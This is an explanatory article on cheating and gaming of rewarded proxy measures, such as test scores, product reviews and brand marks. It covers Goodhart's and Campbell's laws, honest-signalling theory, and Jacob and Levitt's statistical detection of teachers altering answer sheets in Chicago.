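# Cheating on rewarded measures: test scores, product reviews and counterfeit goods

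## Measures, goals and three ways of raising a score

Cheating on a rewarded measure means faking a sign of quality to collect the reward that depends on it. A teacher changes wrong answers on pupils' answer sheets after an exam because the city may close the school if its scores stay low. A seller pays strangers to write five-star reviews of a phone charger. A workshop prints a drug company's name on tablets the company never made. The people who rely on the sign (a school board, a shopper, a patient) usually cannot quickly tell that the quality is missing. Researchers in education, economics and psychology have each described the problem in their own terms. Two of their formulations, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, are now common well outside the fields where they began.

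### Why rewards depend on stand-ins

A *goal* is what the giver of a reward actually wants. A school board, for example, wants children to learn. Nobody can observe learning directly, so the board uses test scores as a *proxy measure*, an observable stand-in for the goal. The *reward* is whatever depends on the proxy measure, which may be teachers' pay or the school's survival. Product reviews and branded goods also involve a goal, a proxy measure and a reward.

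| Case | Goal | Proxy measure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Pupils learn | Test score | Teachers' pay, pupils' promotion to the next grade, the school staying open |
| Online shopping | A good product | Star rating | Sales |
| Branded goods | Genuine manufacture | Brand mark | A higher price than an unmarked product would fetch |

A shopper gives the reward and also suffers the loss if the sign is false. In a school, the board gives the reward, but pupils, who had no say in the arrangement, suffer much of the loss.

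It is rarely possible to reward the goal itself, which would avoid the problem. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, argued that any competition meant to promote an abstract goal has to rank competitors by proxy measures, such as publication counts for scientists, patient numbers for hospitals and standardized test scores for schools. Some parts of a goal cost too much to assess, and others show only in the long run. A shopper has to own a charger for two years to find out whether it lasts, and a patient who recovers after taking a tablet may never find out whether the tablet helped. Braganza added that the parts of a goal that are easiest to count are also the most likely to be included in the proxy, so the damage tends to fall on the parts that are hard to count.

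Even a good proxy covers only a sample of the goal. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2011) uses the example of a vocabulary test, in which a few words stand in for all the words a person knows. If the examiner replaces "feckless" with "parsimonious" and the two words are equally difficult, the average over a large group stays the same, although some individuals do better or worse. The exact choice of words therefore matters little, as long as nobody prepares for those words in particular.

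ASCD's *Teaching to the Test* describes a district that wants pupils to know 500 words and tests them on 25. A teacher gets hold of the test and drills pupils on those 25 words. Suppose a pupil already knew 200 of the 500 words, including 10 of the 25 on the test. After the drill, the pupil gets full marks, which would normally suggest knowledge of all 500 words, but knows only 215.

The publishers of the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam for American schoolchildren, marketed it as a tool for diagnosing pupils' strengths and weaknesses (Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*). Chicago's schools used it in roughly that way until 1996, with little depending on the scores. Then, according to Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat*, the district began to use the same exam to put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of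 its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If a school on probation failed to improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the whole staff. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades now also needed minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up.

By the end of the 1970s, at least 29 American states had minimum competency testing, according to *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025). These programs typically required a passing score for a high school diploma and, in some places, for promotion to the next grade. California later offered bonuses of up to $25,000 per teacher in schools with large gains. Officials attach such consequences partly to sort pupils and schools and partly, as Ho and Polikoff stressed, to direct effort. Teachers who know that the scores count are supposed to try harder even before the results are in.

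Score inflation, a rise in test scores larger than the rise in what students know, can happen even when no money is at stake. The first study to find it took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no tangible sanctions. Koretz concluded that what matters is the pressure educators perceive, so a school's reputation is probably a reward too.

### One teacher, three ways

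Suppose a mathematics teacher prepares her class for a multiple-choice exam by spending several months on fractions. She works out where each pupil goes wrong, until the class can handle fractions in any form. Scores go up because the pupils know more. She has raised the proxy measure by *serving the goal*, as the board hoped when it attached the reward. Her class's results may still look lopsided. In *Rotten Apples*, a study of cheating by teachers in Chicago, Jacob and Levitt (2003) considered a class of this kind and expected it to do particularly well on every fractions question and perhaps worse than average on the rest.

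She could also study old papers, notice that fractions always appear as shaded circles with four answers to choose from, and drill her pupils on shaded circles. They learn to pick the right circle, but many of them couldn't answer the same question if it were written in words. This is *gaming*, which means raising the proxy measure within the rules without a matching gain in the goal. Koretz gave a real example from a test-preparation book for the Massachusetts exams. Questions on Pythagoras's theorem often use triangles whose sides are in simple whole-number ratios such as 3:4:5, and the book suggested memorizing the common ratios. A pupil who does so can answer these questions without being able to use the theorem.

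Finally, she can change pupils' wrong answers to right ones after the exam. This is *cheating*, which means raising the proxy measure by breaking the rules or deceiving those who rely on it. Cheating also includes giving out answers during the exam, or getting the paper early and teaching its exact questions.

Gaming is the hardest of these to pin down, because much of it resembles ordinary teaching. Koretz split it into reallocation and coaching, and the distinction is easiest to see with a little algebra. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be a pupil's performance on each thing that could affect the result. In the simplest version, the test score is a weighted sum,

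S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

and the knowledge that the score should reflect is another weighted sum of the same items,

K = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …

The weights w come from the test, and the weights v from what the board cares about. They never match exactly. Most topics that matter are missing from any one exam paper, so their w is zero while their v is not. Shaded circles affect the score even though nobody cares about them for their own sake.

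*Reallocation* means moving effort from topics with a low w to topics with a high w. Suppose a course has ten equally important topics, the exam covers four of them, and a class has mastered half of each topic. The teacher shifts her time toward the four examined topics, so mastery of those rises to 80 percent and mastery of the other six falls to 30 percent. The score rises from 50 to 80, but average mastery over the whole course is still (4 × 80 + 6 × 30) / 10 = 50. The pupils are better at the four examined topics, but it is a mistake to infer from this how well they know the other six. *Coaching* means working on items that have a w and no v, such as the format of the questions. It can make the score a poor guide even to a topic on the exam, as with the triangles.

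Reallocation helps if the topics that lose time deserved less of it, and a little coaching is fair if the test's format is so odd that it would trip up pupils who know the material. The Wilson Quarterly's *Teach to the Test* defended teaching to the test where the test covers what pupils ought to learn anyway. It objected to too much practice in test-taking technique and to taking time from untested subjects, often art and physical education, for reading and mathematics. Lost art lessons fall outside Koretz's concern, because they do not make a mathematics score a less accurate measure of mathematics. Cutting art is gaming if the board wants educated children, but it may not be if the board wants only numeracy.

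The difference between gaming and cheating can also be small. Chicago's exam had no penalty for guessing, so a pupil who ran out of time lost nothing by filling in the remaining blanks. With four options per question, eight blind guesses earn two extra marks on average. Jacob and Levitt found many classrooms in which nearly every answer sheet ended in a long run of the same letter, all B or all D. Pupils guessing independently were unlikely to have chosen the same letter, so either the teacher had told them which one to use or the teacher had filled in the blanks afterwards.

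On the definitions above, telling pupils in advance to put C in every blank is gaming, because the instruction is within the rules and nobody learns any mathematics from it. Filling in the blanks for them is cheating, even if the teacher is only guessing, because the answers are supposed to be the pupils' own. Both can produce identical answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt called filling in blanks a form of cheating but left it out of their main estimates, partly because a teacher could always claim to have given the advice beforehand, and partly because they thought it categorically different from systematically changing answers to the correct ones. The second reason seems right for a teacher who only gave the advice, but rather generous to one who filled in the blanks.

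Sellers have similar choices. A seller can make a better charger, ask customers for a rating the day after delivery, before a weak battery has had time to fail, or buy reviews. Brand marks leave less room between improving the product and faking the mark, since a factory either has permission to use a mark or does not, although a brand's owner can always put a trusted mark on poorer goods. The temptation to cheat depends heavily on how much it costs to fake the rating or mark.

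### Goodhart, Campbell and the one-line version

Goodhart's law began in central banking. In the early 1970s many central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could influence only slowly and indirectly, and they looked for something nearer to hand to aim at. They chose the quantity of money. The reasoning starts from an identity,

M × V = P × Y

where M is the stock of money, P the price level, Y the quantity of goods and services that the economy produces, and V the "velocity" of money, the number of times a year that the average pound is spent on them. If V is steady, a central bank that holds the growth of money to 5 percent also holds the growth of P × Y, total income in money terms, to about 5 percent. Everything depends on V staying predictable, and for a while it seemed to be. Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, cited an earlier Bank of England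 paper which had judged equations of this general type accurate enough about the past "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

Britain changed its system of monetary control in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), the economist Charles Goodhart described the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The paper is a reprint of one of two that he contributed to a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. By then the relationships between money and income had broken down in many countries. An oil shock, a surge of inflation and a property crash could explain some of this, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money a country had picked as its target. He told the conference that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In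 *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

In Goodhart's account, people adjust their behaviour when the authorities start to act on a number, and the adjustment alters the relationship that made the number useful. This can happen without fraud. Goodhart added that the authorities want to be seen to hit their targets and may let manipulation pass so that they can claim a success, a point that other versions tend to omit.

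Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, worried instead that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. He called these "pessimistic laws" in a paper that circulated for some years before appearing in a journal in 1979. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test.

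*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) put Campbell first and Goodhart second, and treated the two as independent. E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardized testing whom Koretz quoted at length, came before both. He warned in 1951 that the widespread use of a test would in itself weaken the correlation between its scores and what they were supposed to indicate.

The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces the sentence to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) was about the audit of British universities, not money supply. Later authors have applied the name more broadly still, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms it now covers.

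These formulations differ in scope and strength. Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship that a government tries to use as a policy tool. Campbell's is about indicators used in decisions. It allows for degrees, and it includes harm to the activity itself as well as to the number. Strathern's covers any measure and doesn't allow for degrees, which makes it the most memorable and the easiest to contradict. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) groups them all under the label "proxy failure" and observes that the failure is often only partial. Many people now use Goodhart's name for a milder claim of that sort, that a measure becomes less informative once people treat it as a target.

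If the mathematics teacher's school cancels art to make room for more arithmetic, the children's schooling suffers in the way Campbell described. The arithmetic scores may still be a fair guide to arithmetic, in which case Goodhart's sentence does not apply. If she instead teaches as usual and alters the answer sheets at the end of the year, the scores are worthless, but the lessons are no worse.

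## What makes a signal honest

People usually know that a test score, star rating or brand mark could be faked, but most of the time they rely on it anyway. All three are *signals*, observable things from which others infer a quality they cannot see. Those who lack the quality would also benefit from being believed, which raises the question of why signals are ever worth believing. The usual explanation in economics and biology is that those without the quality would lose more by faking the signal than they would gain. A signal that stays informative for this reason is an *honest signal*.

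### A market with no signals

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed what happens when buyers cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. After some months of driving, an owner has a good idea whether the car is a lemon, but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

In a dollar version of the example, used cars are worth anywhere from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. If everyone could see quality, every car would be sold, at an average gain of $500. Since buyers cannot see it, they might start by offering $1,500, the average car's value to them. Owners who value their cars at more than $1,500 then keep them. The cars still on offer are worth $750 on average to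 their owners and $1,125 to buyers, so buyers cut their offer to $1,125. The best of the remaining cars then leave the market, and the rest are worth only about $844 on average to buyers. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average just three quarters of that price to buyers, so the price keeps falling until nobody trades.

Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to understand, and he did not claim the example was realistic. The market's complete collapse depends on the figures. Suppose no car were worth less than $1,000 to its owner. At a price of $2,000 every owner would sell, and the average car would be worth $2,250 to a buyer, so the market would survive. Keeping out the worst goods can therefore preserve trade in the rest, which may be part of the case for licensing doctors and lawyers. Akerlof listed licensing, guarantees and brand names among the institutions that counteract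 the problem.

He also concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place. A firm that makes a durable phone charger but can get only the price of a flimsy one may stop making it, and shoppers who would have paid for the better charger lose out too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

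### A cost that only the good will pay

The owner of a good car can't prove its quality just by saying it is good, because the owner of a lemon can say the same. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when a signal can be more reliable than a claim. He considered an employer who cannot tell how able applicants are until some time after hiring them.

Suppose that over the length of a contract a less able worker is worth $10,000 to an employer and an able one $20,000. Workers can earn a certificate by taking a course that teaches nothing useful for the job but is easier for able people. Counting fees, time and drudgery, the course costs an able worker $7,500 and a less able one $15,000. Employers pay $20,000 to workers with the certificate and $10,000 to those without it. The extra $10,000 is more than the course costs able workers but less than it costs the less able, so only the able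 take it. Employers then find that workers with certificates are worth $20,000, and have no reason to change what they pay.

The general condition is

cost to the good < benefit < cost to the bad.

If the course cost everyone the same, all workers would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

An honest signal of this kind can still leave all workers worse off. If half of them are able and nobody can take the course, employers pay everyone the average, $15,000. With the course available, the less able get $10,000 and the able keep $12,500 after paying for it. The able gain only if they are scarce enough. When they make up a fifth of the workforce, the average wage without certificates is $12,000, so the course leaves them $500 better off.

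If able workers are instead worth $26,000, employers will offer that much to anyone with the certificate. The certificate then adds $16,000 to a worker's pay, more than the $15,000 it costs the less able, so everybody takes the course and the certificate no longer separates the two groups. Employers will cut the offer when they notice that half the people they pay $26,000 are worth $10,000. On these figures the market can settle at $25,000, with about one certificate holder in sixteen being less able. At that wage the certificate adds exactly what it costs the less able, so no more of them have a reason to take the course. Employers could also require a longer course. When the reward grows, the signal stays fully honest only if faking it becomes more expensive.

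Some signals persist even though they convey no information. Using the original figures, with equal numbers of each type of worker, imagine that the course costs everyone $4,000. If employers pay $15,000 to workers with the certificate and $10,000 to those without, whom they assume to be less productive, a worker who skips the course saves $4,000 but loses $5,000 in pay. Everyone therefore takes the course, and employers never see any evidence against their assumption.

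Making a signal easier to fake can damage it as much as raising the reward for it. On Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for one-off online jobs, applicants write a short proposal for each job. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that employers used to value proposals tailored to the job, with good reason, since tailoring took effort and predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Tailoring a proposal more closely, by one standard deviation, helped an applicant as much as asking for $26 less, on bids of $30 to $250. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members an AI tool that wrote a tailored proposal with one click, so the applicants who used it broke no rule. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer then fell by 52 percent. Employers gave more weight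 to applicants' records of past work on the site, which are harder to fake.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals convey no information. Employers there hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, and average wages fell by 5 percent. In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or the overall amount of hiring in the first five months after the tool appeared, but this does not show whether employers were hiring less able people.

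### When faking pays

A teacher can change a wrong answer to a right one in a few seconds, and a bad teacher can do it as easily as a good one. Nobody should believe a test score that a teacher could have altered unless something other than difficulty deters cheating, such as the risk of losing her job. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated law-breaking as a choice people make when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. In his formula, a convicted offender keeps the gain but also receives a penalty. Someone caught cheating on a rewarded measure usually loses the reward as well, so the formula needs a small change.

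Let R be the reward, k the cost of producing the fake, p the chance that somebody detects it, and F the penalty. A cheat who escapes detection ends up with R − k, and one who does not loses k and F. The expected gain is

(1 − p)(R − k) − p(k + F) = (1 − p)R − k − pF,

so faking pays when

(1 − p)R > k + pF.

This assumes a cheat who is indifferent to risk and would get nothing by staying honest. People who could earn the reward properly have less to gain from faking it. The cost k can also include a bad conscience (Spence counted psychic costs), which is one reason many people do not cheat even when they could expect to profit financially.

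The figures below are invented. They describe a seller of phone chargers who is thinking of buying reviews.

| Situation | R | k | p | F | (1 − p)R | k + pF | Does faking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10,000 | $5,000 | 20% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | No |
| Larger reward | $12,000 | $5,000 | 20% | $20,000 | $9,600 | $9,000 | Yes |
| Cheaper fake | $10,000 | $3,500 | 20% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $7,500 | Yes |
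| Larger reward, better detection | $12,000 | $5,000 | 25% | $20,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Penalty that nobody can collect | $10,000 | $5,000 | 20% | $0 | $8,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

The seller's character is the same in every row. Raising the reward by a fifth is enough to make cheating worthwhile, and so is cutting the price of fake reviews by less than a third. The last row shows a seller who can close an account and open another under a new name. To deter that seller, the site would have to detect at least half of all fakes.

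Becker noted that judges commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model this holds only if offenders enjoy risk. For someone indifferent to risk, a 10 percent rise in the chance of conviction has the same effect as a 10 percent rise in the penalty. But raising the chance of detection deters more if being caught also means losing the reward. At the starting point in the table, raising p by a tenth, from 20 to 22 percent, lowers the seller's expected gain by $600, while raising F by a tenth lowers it by $400. Inspectors cost money, though, and announcing a heavier fine costs little. However, a heavy fine does more harm when a check produces a *false positive*, wrongly marking an honest teacher, review or product as fake.

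### Production cost, penalties and physical limits

There are several ways to satisfy the inequality and make faking unprofitable. One is to use a signal that is expensive or difficult to produce for those who lack the quality, as with Spence's course. Honest senders then normally have to spend some money or effort too.

Penalties can keep signals honest even if faking them takes no effort or resources. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), a review of research on animal signals, describes a model in which two animals compete for food or territory and each can signal strength without effort. A weak animal that signals strength will scare off other weak ones, but sooner or later it has to fight a strong one. If the expected harm from injury outweighs the expected gain in food or territory, weak animals do better to signal that they are weak.

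Other signals are physically hard to fake. The calls of toads and stags depend on body size, and a small animal may be unable to sound like a large one. Spence separated signals from *indices*, features such as age that a person cannot choose to change. He added that a changeable feature works like an index if changing it would cost far more than anyone could gain, as when a lender treats owning a house as evidence. In the inequality, k is so large that R hardly matters. The boundary with production cost is blurred, and biologists have disagreed over whether a weak stag is unable to roar like a strong one or could do so but would suffer more for it.

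### The handicap principle and its critics

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that a peacock's train is believable because it is a burden. A male that has survived with such a handicap has passed a test, so a peahen can be confident of his quality. Zahavi extended this into the *handicap principle*, which holds that signals must be a burden to the signaller, and even wasteful, to be reliable.

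Critics objected almost at once. Richard Dawkins pointed out that by the same logic females should prefer males with one leg and one eye. Several mathematical models of Zahavi's original argument did not support it. The principle became widely accepted only after 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that he said vindicated it.

Penn and Számadó think that biologists, including Grafen himself, misread Grafen's model, which they call virtually identical to Spence's. The same increase in display harms a weak male more than a strong one, so exaggerating isn't worth it for the weak male. The model depends on this difference, not on how much the display harms honest males. A heavy burden that falls equally on everyone doesn't separate strong senders from weak ones, as with Spence's course. Honest senders may not need to suffer any harm if lying would harm them enough. The difference can even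 be in the benefit. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a full one, so its begging can be honest even if calling takes the same effort from both.

Zahavi himself said something close to this in a later paper, where he described a reliable signal as "being more costly to a cheater than to an honest individual". Penn and Számadó treat this as a separate and better hypothesis, which he never properly distinguished from the handicap principle.

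Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two ideas on 196 students in Budapest. A computer assigned each sender "high quality" or "low quality", and the sender chose one of two symbols to show a receiver. The receiver then decided whether to give the sender a 1,200-forint prize. All senders wanted the prize, but receivers did well only if they gave it to high-quality senders and refused the others.

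In some games, one symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the other, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more. The prize was between these two amounts, as Spence's condition requires. Senders in these games chose the symbol that matched their type 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the extra cost was 1,500 forints for everyone and 49 percent when the symbols cost the same. The experimenters also varied the price of the stronger symbol for high-quality senders, who paid up to 100 forints or received up to 100 forints for choosing it. This made no significant difference to honesty.

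The result favours the critics, with some reservations. A charge of 100 forints is small beside a prize of 1,200, so this was a weak test of whether waste helps. Even in the best condition, receivers made the right decision only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People evidently reach an honest equilibrium less readily than the theory might suggest.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived a general version of the critics' argument, in which an honest signal can cost its sender nothing or even benefit it directly. The remaining dispute is partly about words, since *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* also accepts that honest signals can be nearly free if faking would be costly enough, but keeps them within a theory of "costly signalling".

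The critics' point changes what a researcher should measure. When a signal is honest, researchers have few cheats to observe, and what honest senders lose by signalling is a poor guide to what a cheat would lose. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, a study of fish, therefore recommends altering animals' signals to make them false and measuring what happens to the animals.

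### Scores, reviews and brand marks

Pupils find it hard to fake a test score in a supervised exam, since a child who cannot do fractions has no easy way to produce the right answers. Learning fractions also takes a weak pupil more effort than a strong one, which helps keep the score honest. But once a district rewards schools for their results on an exam designed for pupils, the score also becomes a signal about the teacher, who may handle the answer sheets afterwards. She can fake the score with very little effort, so only the risk of detection, the penalty and her conscience keep it honest.

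A product review takes a few minutes to write whether it is true or false, so the effort involved does little to separate honest reviews from fake ones. Praise is also not physically hard to fake. Shoppers can believe an ordinary customer mainly because that customer has little to gain by lying. When a seller pays for praise, the reviewer has a reason to lie, and honesty then depends on detection and penalties.

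The penalty for misusing a brand mark depends on who misuses it. If the brand's owner puts it on poorer goods, buyers can punish the owner by not buying again, which Akerlof saw as one of the main uses of a brand name. This penalty grows with the future sales the owner expects. A counterfeiter can copy a simple printed mark cheaply and does not depend on the brand's future, so only legal penalties and hard-to-copy features of the product or packaging hinder counterfeiting. Disappointed buyers who mistake a fake for the real thing will blame the genuine maker.

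## Altered answer sheets in Chicago and Atlanta

Teachers in Chicago in the 1990s had the time and an excuse to alter their pupils' answer sheets. Exam papers reached the schools a week or two early. After the exam, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers before sending them for scoring. They also had little reason to fear punishment. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) cites only one known case in the previous decade in which the district had disciplined staff for cheating on this exam.

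In their main study, *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt tried to estimate how many teachers and administrators cheated. Their data cover pupils in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000. They had each pupil's answer to every question on a reading test and three mathematics tests, along with scores from the year before and the year after. The data include more than 40,000 classes, counting each class once a year. Jacob and Levitt did not have the answer sheets themselves, so they could not look for erasures.

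### Scores that jump and fall back

A teacher who corrects pupils' answers after an exam raises their scores without teaching them anything, so the gain should vanish when they take the next year's exam with somebody else in charge. In one class that Jacob and Levitt suspected, pupils gained an average of 1.7 grade equivalents in a year, where one is normal, and then lost ground the year after.

To find such classes, they ranked every class by its average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. If g₁ is a class's rank this year, and g₂ is the rank of the same pupils' gain next year, then

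SCORE = g₁² + (1 − g₂)².

A class ranked 0.97 this year and 0.05 the next gets 0.97² + 0.95² = 1.84. A class ranked 0.97 and then 0.60 gets 0.97² + 0.40² = 1.10. The second class made a similar leap but then made slightly better than average progress, as one would expect after a year with a good teacher. Squaring gives more weight to extreme ranks. An unremarkable class, ranked 0.70 and then 0.30, gets 0.98, but it would score higher than the second class if the formula simply added the two terms (1.40 against 1.37).

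Scores can also jump and fall back by luck, especially in a small class. Jacob and Levitt therefore wanted separate evidence from the answers.

### Answers that pupils would not have given

The quickest way to cheat is to correct the same run of questions on many answer sheets. To look for this, Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's background and other scores. They then searched each class for the block of identical consecutive answers least likely to have occurred by chance.

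If ten strong pupils each have a 90 percent chance of getting any question right, the probability that all ten get the first five right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200. If ten weak pupils each have a 30 percent chance, the probability that all ten get the last five right is 0.3⁵⁰, or less than one in 10²⁶. The second figure cannot be taken literally, because classmates have had the same lessons and do not answer independently. Jacob and Levitt used such figures only to rank classes.

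A more careful cheat would avoid leaving a block, so they added three other measures:

- How closely the pupils' answers agree over the whole test, particularly when the answers are unexpected.
- How unevenly that agreement is spread. If a teacher corrects a handful of scattered questions for many pupils, agreement will be very high on those questions and ordinary on the rest.
- How far pupils get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with pupils elsewhere in the city who had the same total score.

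They ranked the classes on all four measures and added the squares of the ranks to get a single figure, which they called ANSWERS.

### Estimating how many classes cheated

Some honest classes will have both a high SCORE and a high ANSWERS figure. To allow for them, Jacob and Levitt looked at classes with moderately unusual answers, between the 50th and 75th percentiles, where they expected little cheating. In that range, classes with more unusual answers were only slightly more likely to have a jump and fall in their scores. Among classes with the most unusual answers, that likelihood rises sharply, whereas without cheating it should have kept rising at the same slow rate.

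The size of the excess gives the estimate. In an invented example with 1,000 classes, the gentle slope might imply that 3 of the 50 classes with the most suspicious answers should also have an extreme SCORE. If 14 do, the other 11 classes, or 1.1 percent of the total, need another explanation. The method can therefore estimate how much cheating occurs without identifying which 3 of the 14 classes are honest.

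Jacob and Levitt found cheating in 1.1 to 2.1 percent of classes on any given test, and in 3.4 to 5.6 percent on at least one of the four tests, depending on where they set the cutoff for "extreme". They summarized this as 4 to 5 percent of classes a year.

The estimate assumes that the gentle slope would have continued if every teacher had been honest, which nobody can observe. Some checks support it. When Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classes, the signs of cheating disappeared. Classes that showed signs of cheating on exactly one other test were also about ten times as likely to show them on a given test as classes that showed none on the others. This second check is weaker than it looks, because an unusual but honest style of teaching might also produce these signs in several subjects.

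### The 2002 retest

Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools, had read the research and invited Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for a retest. A few weeks after the spring 2002 exam, specially trained district staff gave 117 classes a different version of it and closely guarded the answer sheets.

Seventy-six of the classes were under suspicion. Fifty-one had odd answers and large gains. Another 21 had odd answers but no large gain, which might mean a weak teacher had cheated to cover up a bad year. Anonymous callers had accused the remaining four. For comparison, Jacob and Levitt included 17 classes with large gains and normal answers, whose teachers they presumed to be good, and 24 classes picked at random.

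The table gives average gains since spring 2001, in points on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

| Classes | Reading, original exam | Reading, retest | Mathematics, original exam | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers, large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Odd answers, ordinary gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Anonymous accusations | 26.2 | 19.4 | not retested | not retested |
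| Normal answers, large gains | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Lack of effort on the retest cannot explain a fall of 16 points. District staff told the pupils that the retest would not count, so some may not have tried very hard, but the randomly chosen classes fell by only 2.3 points in reading and mathematics combined, and the classes of presumed good teachers rose slightly in reading. More than 80 percent of the most suspicious classes fell by more than 7 points in reading, the largest fall in any presumed good teacher's class, so a few disastrous classes do not account for the averages either.

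The mathematics results are less clear. Even on the retest, the most suspicious classes had gained more than the city average of 16.9 points. Jacob and Levitt had to pick classes before the next year's scores existed, so they could not use the second half of the SCORE formula. They relied on large gains instead, and some of those were probably real. They also retested a class on all three mathematics sections even if they suspected cheating on only one.

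Of the four measures, getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was by far the best predictor of a fall in scores on the retest. Identical blocks of answers looked the most striking but were a rather poor predictor.

Scores fell by more than a full grade in 29 classes. The district investigated these classes further by visiting the schools and checking the answer sheets for erasures. Jacob and Levitt later reported that the district had begun disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff.

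### Missed cheats and accused teachers

The retest mostly covered extreme cases. To test the method on milder ones, Jacob and Levitt altered the records of real classes on a computer and checked whether the method detected the changes.

| Simulated change | How often the method flagged the class |
|---|---|
| Cheat corrects 3 consecutive answers for a quarter of the class | 4% |
| Cheat corrects 3 scattered answers for a quarter of the class | 2% |
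| Cheat corrects 6 consecutive answers for half the class | more than 50%, less than 60% |
| Cheat corrects 6 scattered answers for half the class | 34% |
| Good teacher raises half the class by 6 questions | 2% |

Test scores vary so much from year to year that a modest amount of cheating is hard to detect. The estimate of 4 to 5 percent is therefore probably too low, and it leaves out subtler methods such as giving pupils extra time.

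The share of accusations that are false depends on how many teachers cheat, as well as on the 2 percent risk of flagging a good teacher. Suppose 1,000 classes all made gains as large as those in the simulation, and teachers cheated in 50 of them. If the method catches half the cheats, it flags 25 of those classes. It also flags 2 percent of the 950 honest classes, which is 19. Of the 44 teachers flagged, 43 percent would be very good teachers who hadn't cheated.

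More generally, if b is the share of classes that cheat, d the share of cheats that a check catches, and f the share of honest classes that it flags, then the share of flagged classes that are honest is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db].

If 200 of the 1,000 classes had cheated, the check would flag 100 guilty classes and 16 honest ones, so only about 14 percent of the suspects would be innocent. The same evidence against a teacher is stronger in a district where cheating is common. That is an awkward thing to explain to the teacher. (The 2 percent figure is for outstanding teachers. Honest classes with ordinary gains should set off the alarm less often.)

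A second, different check can clear most of the honest classes flagged by mistake. Suppose a retest correctly identifies 80 percent of cheating classes and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. If the 44 suspect classes in the first example were retested, 20 guilty classes and about one innocent class would remain under suspicion. This assumes that the honest classes flagged by the first check are no more likely than other honest classes to do badly on a retest. The 80 and 5 percent rates are consistent with the 2002 reading results, although 17 classes are too few to be sure how often an honest class would fail.

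### How teachers responded to the 1996 reforms

In 1996, Chicago began to put schools on probation and hold pupils back based on the results of this exam. Jacob and Levitt used the change to test whether higher stakes led to more cheating. They found no statistically significant rise across the city as a whole, but a large one among low-scoring classes.

For a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.65 percentage points, and the new promotion rule raised it by about 0.43. (The paper's text reverses these figures, but its results table implies this order.) The usual rate was 1.1 percent, so a class facing both policies became roughly twice as likely to cheat. Classes one standard deviation above average, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change.

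Something else might have happened to low-scoring classes after 1996. But the pattern remained when Jacob and Levitt compared only classes in the same school and year, so it cannot be due simply to a bad principal or a troubled neighbourhood. Other details also fit the idea that teachers weighed costs and benefits:

- Classes that mixed two grades were 65 percent less likely to cheat. Pupils in them sat two different papers, so a cheat needed two sets of correct answers.
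- Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes for it.
- Cheating was less common in classes with many pupils whose scores the district left out of its official figures.
- Teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally.

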